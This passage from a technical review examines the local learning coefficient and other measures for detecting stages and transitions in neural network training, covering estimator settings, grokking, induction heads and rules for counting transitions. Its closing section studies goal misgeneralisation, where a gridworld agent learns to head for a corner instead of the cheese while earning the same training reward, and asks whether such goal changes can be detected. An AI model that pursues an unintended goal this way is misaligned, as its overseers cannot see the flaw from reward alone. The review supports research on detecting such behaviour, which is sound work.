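3. Change the weights by −(η/2) · [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)], where η is the step size, and add random noise with variance η to every weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps hundreds or thousands of times to form a chain.
5. Discard the losses recorded before the chain settled (the burn-in), average the rest, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.

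Researchers usually run several chains with different noise and average the results.

### Choosing the settings

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The chain hasn't spread out by the time it ends, so the estimate is too low | The loss explodes, and the estimate is too high or not a number |
| Localisation γ | The chain escapes to weights with a lower loss, and the estimate may turn negative | The samples stay so close to the checkpoint that they barely register the shape of the loss |
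| Inverse temperature β | The samples spread far from the checkpoint and describe a wider region | The gradient overwhelms the noise, which forces smaller steps and longer chains |
| Chain length | The loss is still rising when the chain ends, so the estimate is too low | Extra computation with no gain in accuracy |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They recommend checking it with the acceptance probability, a quantity from older sampling methods that drops when numerical errors become large, and keeping its average between 0.90 and 0.95. Checking one step in twenty is enough. If the average is lower, the step size should be smaller. Their appendix gives the opposite instruction, which contradicts its own explanation that large steps cause the errors. Larger networks also need smaller steps. In their tests on linear networks, they used 5 × 10⁻⁷ with chains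 of 10,000 steps for about 1,000 parameters, and 2 × 10⁻⁸ with 50,000 steps for about 100 million.

A short calculation shows what strong localisation does. Along a direction in which the loss rises as ½aw², the pull towards the checkpoint reduces the contribution from 1/2 to

½ · nβa / (nβa + γ).

A direction with nβa equal to γ therefore contributes half as much to the estimate as it should, and one with a much smaller nβa contributes almost nothing. This probably explains why Lakkapragada's LLC estimates for polynomials of degree d, fitted to inputs between −1 and 1 or in a narrower range, were below the expected value of about d/2, and lower still for the narrower ranges. High powers of small numbers are tiny (0.5²⁰ is about one millionth), so the loss hardly depends on their coefficients, and with γ = 1 the estimator counts those directions as nearly flat. Lakkapragada suggests instead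 that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited range, but this can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

Setting β to 1/ln n makes nβ large on large datasets, so the sampler needs very small steps to stay stable. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues replace the dataset size with the batch size m and use nβ = m/ln m, which is about 21.7 for a batch of 100. Changing nβ changes which neighbourhood the samples describe, so studies that use different values may report different LLCs for the same network.

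Plotting each chain's running estimate against steps reveals most failures. The estimate should rise and level off, and a steady upward slope means that the chain is too short. Hoogland and colleagues also reuse the same random noise and the same sequence of batches at every checkpoint, which smooths the LLC curve without changing its overall shape. They warn that settings that work on the final checkpoint can make chains diverge on earlier ones, which is a reason to test several checkpoints before fixing the settings for the whole run. Retuning at every checkpoint would mix changes in the sampler with changes in the network.

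### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of the local learning coefficient assumes a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training usually hasn't reached one. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) lists this first among the method's limitations. The estimator still returns a number, but it is unclear what that number measures.

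Treating the loss near the checkpoint as a plane gives a rough size for the error caused by a nonzero gradient. If the gradient has length g, the samples drift downhill until the localisation stops them, and the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ. With nβ = 144.8 and γ = 5, a gradient of 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 0.4, and a gradient of 0.1 lowers it by about 42. Raising γ to 100 reduces the second error to about 2, but the estimate then leaves out more of the gently curved directions. A fall in the estimated LLC can therefore come from a larger gradient, and logging the gradient's length next to the LLC helps to rule this out.

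Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the localisation is strong enough. They used γ of 100 or more for their language models, whereas Lau and colleagues recommend 1 to 10.

Weight decay causes a related problem that persists after training ends. A network trained with it settles where the pull of the decay balances the gradient of the loss, not at a minimum of the loss alone. In their experiments with an explicit weight penalty, Lau and colleagues left the penalty out of the loss they sampled from, so even a fully converged checkpoint was not quite a minimum of that loss. The resulting bias in the estimate should be small when the penalty is weak, but many grokking experiments use a strong one.

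*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how far a perturbed network's output probabilities diverge from the checkpoint's, instead of measuring the loss. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint minimises it and no localisation term is needed. The paper also claims to estimate the local volume reasonably well from a few samples, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle. However, the estimate describes how robust the network's current behaviour is, whether or not that behaviour fits the data.

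### Accuracy and cost

The best evidence that the estimator works comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the exact learning coefficients of these networks, and no such formula is available for most other networks. Lau and colleagues tested 545 randomly generated linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and the estimates matched the theoretical values well across that range. The estimates were also accurate at solutions found by training.

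Estimates match the theory less closely in other cases. Lakkapragada trained networks that squeeze 100 inputs through r units before producing 100 outputs, for which the theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to his estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², which is the right shape, but the coefficients are 13% and 14% too small. For transformers the true value is unknown, and Wang and colleagues trust only the ordering of their estimates, so a head with a higher estimate probably has a higher LLC.

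Some purposes only require LLC estimates to rank models correctly. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on the CIFAR-10 dataset with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached zero training loss, so the loss didn't distinguish them, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy.

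Estimating the LLC during training takes considerable compute. In the runs that varied the learning rate, Lau and colleagues estimated it every 1,000 training steps, using a chain of 3,000 steps. The sampling batches were four times the size of the training batches, so estimation processed about 12 times as many images as training did. Hoogland and colleagues used around 200 hours on an A100 GPU to follow a language model with 3 million parameters, running 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. With fewer chains, additional runs took about 2 hours each on a TPU. The estimates for different checkpoints don't depend on one another, so one can compute them in parallel while training continues.

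### The LLC and the Hessian trace in grokking

Cullen and colleagues studied addition modulo 53 in a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their inputs. They trained it on 40% of the pairs, about 1,120 examples, with 100 different random seeds. To estimate the local learning coefficient at each checkpoint, they ran three chains of 600 draws after 100 steps of burn-in, with β = 30/n. This gives nβ = 30, whereas the usual β = 1/ln n would give about 160. They treat the estimates as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

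Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy (on pairs held back from training) stayed low. The LLC, computed only from the training pairs, rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. The same pattern appeared for other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays. One would expect this if the network was moving from a complex memorised solution to a simpler general one.

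The researchers also tracked the Hessian trace. They estimated it without building the Hessian H by averaging vᵀHv over 100 random vectors v with independent entries, which gives the trace in expectation. The LLC and trace curves agreed closely until the end of grokking, and both peaked before the network generalised. After accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling to a plateau, but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still removing directions the network didn't need while sharpening those that remained. This is possible, since a loss that changed from w₁² + w₂² to 10w₁² would lower the LLC from 1 to 1/2 and raise the trace from 4 to 20, but they did not test the explanation directly.

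The result favours neither measure for early warning, since both curves peaked at about the same time. The trace probably takes less compute, because it needs 100 Hessian-vector products per checkpoint, while the LLC needs 2,100 sampling steps. As with the early peak in synergy, one can recognise these peaks only in retrospect, and the averages over 100 runs don't show how long before the jump one could have recognised them in a single run. The LLC is more useful after the jump, because it shows a change continuing when accuracy no longer moves.

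Cullen and colleagues' formulas don't account for the fall in the LLC. For a modulus p and K hidden neurons, they derive an LLC of at most ½pK for the memorised solution and a reference value of ½K(3p − 1) for the general one. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are 27,136 and 80,896, so the general solution should have the higher LLC. Part of the reason is that the memorised formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues note that the general solution's value would be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct neurons, but the network would have to use no more than about a third of them for that value to fall below the memorised solution's. In their experiments, the final LLC does grow in proportion to both p and K, as the formula for the general solution predicts. A wider network therefore has a higher LLC even when it has learned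 the same task equally well, so no single LLC value can show that a network has reached a general solution.

Lakkapragada asked whether the LLC could predict when a network would grok. He trained 500 networks on the same task with 40% of the pairs, and estimated the LLC before and after grokking for the 168 that grokked. The idea came from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. If grokking works similarly, the logarithm of the time it takes should be linear in the change in free energy. The slope was consistent, but the fit was poor (a low R²), so the change in free energy explained little of the variation between runs. The direction of the slope is also hard to count as support, since the formula as printed predicts a positive slope and the data gave a negative one. The poor fit isn't very surprising, because reaction rates depend on the height of the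 barrier between two states, while the two LLC estimates describe only the states on either side. Lakkapragada leaves measuring the barrier to future work.

He repeated the test on 60 tiny networks that go through several abrupt changes during training. The sign of the slope depended on the rule used to identify the changes, and he calls the result inconclusive.

### One component at a time

An LLC for the whole network shows that something changed but not where, so Wang and colleagues refine it in two ways. The weight-refined LLC applies the same definition to a single component, such as one attention head, while all other weights stay fixed. In practice, they project each sampling step onto that component's weights. The data-refined LLC keeps the weights but computes the loss on a different kind of text, which measures how much the component matters for that text.

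Wang and colleagues applied both to the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into training stages using its overall LLC. The heads' curves were similar at first and then separated. They grouped the curves with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, using only the curves' values over time. Separately, they classified the heads by behaviour. Some attended to the previous token, some attended to the current token, and some carried out induction. The rest mostly helped predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps. The clusters matched these behavioural types.

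This use of the LLC comes closest to finding a mechanism without a description of it. Researchers could obtain the curves and clusters without naming a type of head, but they still had to choose the number of clusters and study the heads to find out what each cluster did. The clustering also used curves from the whole run, so it doesn't show how early one could have told the groups apart.

In the second layer, heads with a low final LLC tended to follow simple rules such as induction or bracket matching, while heads with a high final LLC had memorised more multigrams. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information the weights hold about the data.

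Two induction heads had nearly the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, but when measured on computer code, one had a much higher LLC than the other. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head separately and checked where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these places more often involved punctuation and special characters, as predicted.

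They also used the output of a one-layer transformer as the text, because such a model can predict only fairly simple multigrams. Midway through training, the LLCs computed on this text began to diverge from those computed on ordinary text, as if the heads were losing some information about simple patterns. The drop was unexpectedly large for the multigram heads in the first layer. This led the researchers to a circuit that a list of known head types would not have included, in which heads in both layers work together to predict more complex multigrams. They found support for the circuit with other methods.

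Refined estimates have the problems of the ordinary LLC and some of their own. The data-refined definition assumes that the head's weights are at a local minimum for the chosen text, which is less likely when the model was trained on something else. A head's LLC also depends on the fixed weights around it, so its curve can change because another part of the network changed. The computation grows with the number of components, since every head needs its own chains at every checkpoint.

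## Turning curves into transitions and comparing the counts

Summarising a training run by the number of transitions in a measure's curve requires a detection rule, which sets how abrupt a change must be to count and how many checkpoints to compare when looking for one. A transition here means a change that such a rule picks out, and a stage boundary is a point where a rule divides a run into two periods. Two measures may give different counts for the same run because they respond to different things, or only because their users chose different rules.

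### One series, four counts

Suppose a measure takes these values at checkpoints 0 to 10:

100, 98, 96, 70, 68, 66, 64, 40, 38, 36, 34

Most people would see two sudden drops, from 96 to 70 and from 64 to 40, within a slow decline. A simple way to find such places automatically is the second difference, which compares the change after a checkpoint with the change before it:

D(t) = [f(t + s) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − s)],

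where f(t) is the value at checkpoint t and s is the spacing between the checkpoints compared. At checkpoint 2 with a spacing of 1, this is (70 − 96) − (96 − 98) = −24.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D with spacing 1 | 0 | −24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| D with spacing 3 | none | none | 24 | 2 | 2 | −22 | 22 | none | none |

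The rule flags a checkpoint when the absolute value of D reaches a threshold. With a spacing of 1, a threshold of 20 flags four checkpoints and a threshold of 23 flags two. With a spacing of 3, the same thresholds flag three and one, respectively.

None of these counts is a mistake, but they don't reliably give the number of drops. The rule flags four checkpoints at spacing 1 because each drop has a beginning and an end. The count of two matches the number of drops only by accident, since both flags belong to the first drop and the rule misses the second. At spacing 3 the rule has no values for the first three checkpoints or the last three, so it can't flag the start of the first drop.

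Keeping only the checkpoint with the largest second difference avoids the need to choose a threshold. Kangaslahti and colleagues used a rule of this kind to place the breakthrough in each POLCA curve. The rule always returns one point, apart from ties (here, checkpoints 2 and 3 tie at spacing 1). It is therefore convenient for dating a known transition, but it can't show that a transition occurred or count several.

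Noise affects second differences more than it affects the curve. If each value has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the second difference has standard deviation √6 σ, or about 2.4σ. Hoogland and colleagues report that repeated LLC estimates for their linear-regression transformer had an average standard deviation of 4.2. On a flat curve, noise of that size would push about 5% of the second differences past a threshold of 20. Over the 190 checkpoints they used for this model, that would give about ten false transitions, which is why they smooth the curve before looking for changes.

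### Plateaus, hidden states and fitted lines

Hoogland and colleagues mark the pauses between changes rather than the changes themselves. They fit a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates with a Gaussian process, compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step, and place a stage boundary wherever the slope is zero.

At a peak or trough, the slope crosses zero and the boundary is clear. If the curve only pauses on its way up or down, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it, so the rule needs a tolerance below which a slope counts as flat. The rule also requires the curve to be flatter at a boundary than at neighbouring points, because otherwise a single pause would produce several boundaries.

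Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to use the step or its logarithm, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

They use the logarithm because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. But this choice also affects which pauses count as boundaries. The slope against the logarithm of time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the time, so a late decline looks steeper than an early one at the same rate. In the worked series, the slow decline is always 2 per checkpoint, but its slope against the logarithm of the checkpoint number is about 7 just after the first drop and about 15 just after the second. Without smoothing, a tolerance of 5 therefore gives no boundaries, 10 gives one and 20 gives two. Peaks and troughs are in the same places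 on either scale.

A hidden Markov model assumes that a run is in one of a few hidden states at each checkpoint, that each state produces measurements with its own typical values and spread, and that the run moves between states with fixed probabilities. Fitting the model gives the most likely state at each checkpoint, and a transition is a change in that state.

In the worked series, a model with three states would put checkpoints 0 to 2, 3 to 6 and 7 to 10 in separate states, giving two transitions. With only two states, the best fit groups checkpoints 0 to 6 together, so the first drop no longer counts as a transition. The analyst has to choose the number of states or a criterion for choosing it.

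In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), Hu and colleagues applied this method to five tasks: modular addition, sparse parity, predicting masked words in text, and classifying MNIST and CIFAR-100 images. Unlike the other rules, theirs can take several metrics at once, so a change of state is defined by the combination of metrics rather than by any single one.

They use "phase transition" differently, for a period in which the loss curve changes concavity (from bending upwards to downwards, or the reverse) and the model does not return to chance performance afterwards. They use the hidden states mainly to compare runs. They call states that some runs pass through and others skip "detour states", and use linear regression to relate these detours to how long a run takes to converge.

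*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) instead fits each curve with straight segments joined at breakpoints. It chooses the number of breakpoints with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a closer fit but penalizes each extra parameter. In active learning, a model selects the examples that people should label next, so the paper's curves are plotted against labelling budget instead of training time. On the worked series, four breakpoints, at checkpoints 2, 3, 6 and 7, give a perfect fit, so this rule too would count each drop twice. However, the published method also requires that at least two of its four curves bend significantly near the same point and that the leading component change there.

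An appendix to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is a rare published check of how much such choices matter in practice. The study's agents have policies (rules for choosing actions) that pass through recognisable phases during training. An agent enters a phase when the distance between its policy and the nearest example of that phase falls below a fraction δ of a reference distance.

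For δ between 0.08 and 0.16, the median number of checkpoints between the middle and final phases stayed within 25% of its value at δ = 0.15. The median gap between the first and middle phases was less stable, growing by up to 43% as δ fell and staying within 10% only for δ between 0.12 and 0.16. When δ is small, fewer runs come close enough to the middle phase for the rule to detect it. The medians include only runs in which the rule detected all three phases, so changing δ also changes which runs are compared. The rule requires examples of each phase, so it can't be used when the phases are unknown.

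### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues give the most detailed account of stages found with a label-agnostic measure. They trained their two-layer, attention-only language model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text, and most of their analysis used checkpoints taken every 100 steps. The plateau rule divided training into five stages, with boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure in each stage.

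| Stage | Steps | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | +26.4 | It learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | +22.5 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed, and later tokens became easier to predict than earlier ones |
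| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | +1.77 | They found nothing |

For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The match was closest around step 900, when the cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) above its lowest possible value. Setting the position embeddings to zero made almost no difference to the loss before that step but a growing difference afterwards. The plateau may depend partly on the tokeniser, because the vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens and each pair of tokens would be rarer with a larger one.

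The induction circuit grows during LM3 and LM4. In this circuit, a head in the first layer records which token came before each position, and a head in the second layer uses this record to continue a repeated sequence. During LM2, before any attention pattern or output had changed, the heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions. A progress measure should give this kind of early sign, but finding it required knowing which heads to examine.

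The smallest change in LLC, the fall of 1.57 in LM3, is worth taking seriously despite its size because all five runs, which had different initializations and data orders, went through stages LM1 to LM4, including the fall. But the rule divided LM5 further in three of the five runs, so the same rule on the same architecture gives five stages in some runs and more in others. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the extra divisions because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training.

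They also had some freedom in matching stages to changes, because they had many metrics to choose from and looked for matches after locating the stages. Some agreement would therefore be likely even if the boundaries were badly placed. A stricter test would place boundaries at random and count how often they coincide with a comparable change. The search found no match for LM5, which is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the search did not match every stage. But this leaves open whether nothing important happened after step 17,000 or an important change occurred in something they did not measure.

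### The bump in the loss

The loss curves of transformers that learn induction often have a small bump, where the loss briefly rises or stalls before falling again. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that this bump coincides with the formation of induction heads in models with more than one layer. It is one of the few cases where an ordinary loss curve appears to show a mechanism forming.

The two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues had a bump too, and the LLC had already begun to fall before it, in stage LM3. In their one-layer model, the LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, also before a noticeable bump in the loss. A one-layer model can't build the two-layer induction circuit, so a bump, or a fall in LLC followed by a bump, doesn't by itself identify induction. They did not investigate closely why the LLC fell in the one-layer model.

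At step 900, the predictions of both the one-layer and two-layer models came closest to the token-pair frequencies, and both models started to use positions and to improve on common sequences. But this was the second stage boundary in the one-layer model and the first in the two-layer model, so matching the models' boundaries by number would have paired different events.

### Five stages in a regression transformer

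Each input to the regression transformer contained up to eight examples, each giving a point's four coordinates and a noisy weighted sum of them. The weights changed from one input to the next, so the model had to work them out from the examples, a simple form of in-context learning. It trained for 500,000 steps.

| Stage | Steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | It learned to predict zero, the best guess for a model that ignores the examples |
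| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | It became worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights began to shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | Both trends continued, and the shrinking spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | They found nothing |

The LLC rose during LR2 and fell during LR3 and LR4. In those two stages the model kept improving on ordinary inputs, but its predictions got worse on inputs drawn from a much wider distribution than its training data. A developer who watched only the test loss on typical inputs would have missed this.

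Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the vanishing normalisation weights explain part of the fall in LLC. When such a weight is exactly zero, some weights in the next layer no longer affect the output, which lowers the LLC. They do not claim that this caused the fall, because the argument requires the weights to be exactly zero and other changes may have contributed. A stage in which the network simplifies itself fits the free energy formula, but an idealised Bayesian learner would not have settled on the more complex solution first. They describe a full account of these stages as an open problem.

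All five runs of this model, each with a different seed, went through the same five stages with little variation, but they cover only one architecture and one task. The runs also shared a learning-rate schedule, which is a common source of false transitions. The learning rate rose until about step 250,000, halfway through training, and then fell. No stage boundary is near that step, so the peak probably didn't produce any of them.

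### Curvature and weight norm on the same runs

Hoogland and colleagues also computed the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for the regression model, using batches of 1,024 examples. These statistics showed only one of the four boundaries found with the LLC.

Early in LR2, the LLC and the curvature rose together. At about step 20,000, the curvature began to fall while the LLC kept rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, but from about step 120,000 the curvature rose again while the LLC kept falling. According to Hoogland and colleagues, the two measures differ because the Hessian statistics depend on the few steepest directions, which hides changes in the many nearly flat ones.

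That explanation is plausible, but the comparison treats the LLC boundaries as correct and judges the Hessian by them. The curvature has a peak near step 20,000 and a trough near step 120,000, and the plateau rule would count both as boundaries. The peak lies in the middle of LR2, where the LLC curve has no boundary. Calling the peak a false alarm would require evidence, independent of the LLC, about what the model was doing at step 20,000.

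The weight norm also agrees with the LLC in some settings and disagrees in others. On modular addition the two are hard to tell apart. The LLC of a small network that groks, estimated from training data alone, follows the test loss closely, and the weight norm of a similar network follows it nearly as well. So few distinct things happen in such a simple training run that many different measures will follow it. Someone who had tried both measures only on modular addition could reasonably have concluded that the LLC gives the same information as the norm but takes more compute.

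In the later stages of the regression model's training, the LLC falls while the weight norm rises, so the network becomes simpler as measured by the LLC. There is no general reason for the two to move together. In the free energy formula, the LLC's term grows with the number of examples, while the norm appears only in a term that doesn't, and only when the prior is Gaussian.

The training settings probably account for part of the contrast. The regression model was trained without weight decay, whereas grokking experiments usually apply it strongly, so the model finds a simpler solution as its weights shrink. The language model did use weight decay, and Hoogland and colleagues plotted its weight norm with the same smoothing and slopes as the loss and the LLC, but they don't report how many plateaus the norm has.

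### The counts side by side

The table lists each measure's results on modular addition and on the two transformers. A dash means that neither Hoogland and colleagues nor the groups named in the row report a count. The modular-addition column combines results from different groups, whose networks used different moduli and architectures, so its rows do not describe a single run.

| Measure | Modular addition | Language model | Regression model |
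|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | One late drop, dated by an accuracy threshold | Plotted, no count | Two of the four LLC boundaries clearly visible by eye |
| Weight norm | One early peak, then a fall, read by eye (Varma and colleagues) | Plotted, no count | Plotted, no count |
| Restricted loss | Three phases, read by eye together with excluded loss and test loss (Nanda and colleagues) | – | – |
| Similarity between checkpoints | Gradual change, no count (Chou and colleagues) | – | – |
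| Turning points in the outputs | – | Two forms; every pair of directions must agree | Four forms in one run, by the same rule |
| LLC | One peak, then a fall, read by eye (Cullen and colleagues) | Four boundaries, plateau rule | Four boundaries, plateau rule |
| Hessian statistics | One peak, then a late rise, read by eye (Cullen and colleagues) | – | One of the four LLC boundaries |
| POLCA | No count; on three-digit addition, one breakthrough per curve by construction (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | – | – |

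The regression model has four LLC boundaries and four forms, but they do not all occur at similar steps. The last form is near step 169,000, in the middle of LR4 and far from the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000. The language model's two forms, near steps 7,000 and 17,700, are much closer to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. Matching counts are therefore weak evidence of agreement, and it is better to compare the steps at which each measure changes.

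The number of phases reported in modular addition also depends on the researchers' judgment. Nanda and colleagues describe three phases, while Clauw and colleagues describe five for synergy. Neither group used an automatic rule, and they studied different architectures, so we can't conclude that synergy detects two transitions that restricted loss misses.

The date of even a single transition depends on the threshold used to define it. Chou and colleagues use a threshold of 5% of the eventual test accuracy, Truong and colleagues 90%, and Mehendale and Chopra 95%. In Mehendale and Chopra's runs, the Fourier restricted loss gave about 2,000 steps of warning by the 95% threshold. But average test accuracy had reached 16% a thousand steps before the warning, so by the 5% threshold the warning would on average have come after grokking began.

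### Misses and false alarms

A sharp change in behaviour can come from components that all grow smoothly. If a behaviour needs three components and its strength is the product of theirs, it is at 12.5% of its final strength when each component is at 50%, and at 73% when each is at 90%. A detection rule applied to the behaviour may therefore flag a transition when nothing inside the network is changing abruptly.

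Induction heads seem to be an example. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic data and held chosen internal activations fixed throughout training to see how the rest developed. They identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the sudden change in the loss. Someone who counted transitions in the loss would find one event, although three subcircuits developed, and would probably date all three too late.

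The reverse error, which POLCA was designed to avoid, is to miss sudden changes because they add up to a smooth curve. If ten skills each appear suddenly, one per checkpoint, and each lowers the loss by the same amount, the total loss is a straight line and no rule will find a transition in it.

A measure's scoring can also create a transition. Suppose that a model writes ten-digit answers and that its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. If errors are independent, the share of answers with every digit correct is about 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and 100%. The per-digit curve is straight, so every second difference is zero. The whole-answer curve for the same model gains 65 points in the last step, and a threshold of 20 points flags it.

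For this reason, it is risky to identify a transition from accuracy alone. The restricted losses are better here because a loss reflects partial progress. The LLC does not rely on all-or-nothing scoring either, but if the sampler diverges on some checkpoints, the estimates can jump in a way that looks like a transition. Repeating them with a smaller step size is a check that takes little compute.

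Sparse checkpoints can hide a transition completely. If only every fifth checkpoint in the worked series had been saved, the values would be 100, 66 and 34, with a second difference of 2. Neither drop would be visible, and the decline would look nearly steady.

The regression model has the same problem at full scale. Hoogland and colleagues saved 100 checkpoints at even intervals across the 500,000 steps and another 90 at logarithmic intervals. With only the evenly spaced checkpoints, the first one after the start of training would have been at step 5,000, well after the boundary at step 1,000. Logarithmic spacing alone would have left wide gaps late in the run, around the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000. Using both adds little overhead and is probably safest when the transition times are unknown.

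Hoogland and colleagues expect the LLC of a whole network to show only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning. A single new head or a small memorised fact may shift it by less than the noise. A network could still have learned many things during a run whose LLC shows no boundaries.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of the studies in the table applies one counting rule to the norm, a restricted loss, a similarity score, the LLC and POLCA on the same run, though some do part of this. Hoogland and colleagues treated the loss, the norm and the LLC of each model identically up to the last step, but then used only the LLC to place boundaries. Mehendale and Chopra applied one rule, the point at which a measure has completed half its change, to the Fourier losses and the number of directions needed in the same 29 runs. Their comparison is the most informative about timing,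 because differences between the curves can't come from the rule. But the rule gives one date per curve, so the counts can't differ. The active-learning study applies one rule to all four of its curves, though not along a training run.

A fair comparison would start by computing every measure at the same checkpoints of one run. The thresholds also need a common scale, because a change of 20 means something different for an LLC, a loss and a CKA score, which never exceeds 1. Dividing each curve by the standard deviation of its repeated estimates would help for noisy measures such as the LLC. The weight norm has no sampling noise, so its curve could reasonably be divided by the ordinary variation between neighbouring checkpoints instead.

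It would be better to report how the count changes over a range of thresholds and spacings than to report a single count. In the worked series, at spacing 1, the count is four for thresholds up to 22, two for thresholds above 22 and up to 24, and zero above 24. A transition that appears across a wide range of settings is more credible than one that appears only in a narrow range. He et al.'s test with time-shifted measures would then show whether agreement between measures is more than coincidence.

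The threshold for counting a transition also has to account for the number of curves, or POLCA will appear to find far more transitions in a run than the other measures even if nothing has happened. The weight norm gives one curve for a network, or a few dozen if each matrix is logged separately. POLCA in the three-digit addition model followed 5,000 output digits along 50 directions, which makes up to 250,000 curves before filtering and clustering. A rule that wrongly flags 1% of flat curves would produce about 2,500 false transitions for POLCA and almost none for the norm.

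## What a flagged transition can say about an unknown goal

A transition that persists across changes of threshold, spacing and seed is probably real, but its timing doesn't show what changed. For an unfamiliar system, the most important question is whether its goal changed. But a gain in skill or a simpler way of computing the same answers can also produce a step in the same curve.

### An agent that heads for the corner

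Suppose researchers train an agent to reach a target in a square room, and the target is in the top-left corner in every training episode. An agent that has learned "go to the target" and one that has learned "go to the corner" earn the same reward and behave differently only after someone moves the target. If the agent then runs competently to the empty corner, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation. If an agent switches from one goal to the other partway through training, a progress measure can help detect the switch only if the switch changes the measure's value.

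In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues trained almost exactly this agent. The agent is a mouse, the target is cheese, and the room is an 11 × 11 grid of open cells inside a wall. The mouse and cheese start in different cells, which gives 14,520 possible states. Reaching the cheese after T steps earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where the discount rate γ is slightly below 1, so shorter paths earn more. With γ = 0.975, a 10-step path earns 0.80 and a 20-step path earns 0.62.

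Another setting, α, is the probability that the cheese is placed in a random cell. Otherwise it goes in the top-left corner. Setting α to 0 gives the corner example, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in earlier work that agents trained this way head for the corner wherever the cheese is. When α is 1, the corner has no special status. At values in between, agents pass through recognisable phases.

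| Phase | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is |
| 2a | Takes a shortest path to the corner and ignores the cheese |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese |

Phase 2b is roughly "go to the corner" and phase 3 is "go to the target". The room is small enough for the researchers to compute the agent's regret exactly. Regret is the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own.

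They trained about 25 agents from different random seeds at each of eight combinations of α and γ. All the settings led to phase 1 early in training, but what followed varied. When γ was 0.99, some agents went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, and some of those with α = 0.47 had not reached phase 3 after 5 billion environment steps.

### The LLC where both goals earn the same reward

Elliott and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, the free energy formula holds for reinforcement learning with regret in place of the loss. They then estimated the LLC of 23 agents trained with α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975. The table gives the average in each phase and the spread between agents.

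| Phase | LLC on the training mix of episodes | LLC on episodes with the cheese in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 ± 3.4 | 44.6 ± 5.8 |
| 2b | 106.8 ± 16.2 | 102.5 ± 34.1 |
| 3 | 561.5 ± 40.5 | 245.7 ± 149.2 |

The steps are clear on the training mix. In the last column, phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret when the cheese is in the corner, so no test of reward on those episodes could distinguish them. The average LLC still more than doubles between these phases. It can change even when regret does not, because it depends on what the agent would do if its weights were slightly different. Small changes to the weights may disturb a policy that reads the cheese's position more than they disturb one that simply moves up and left.

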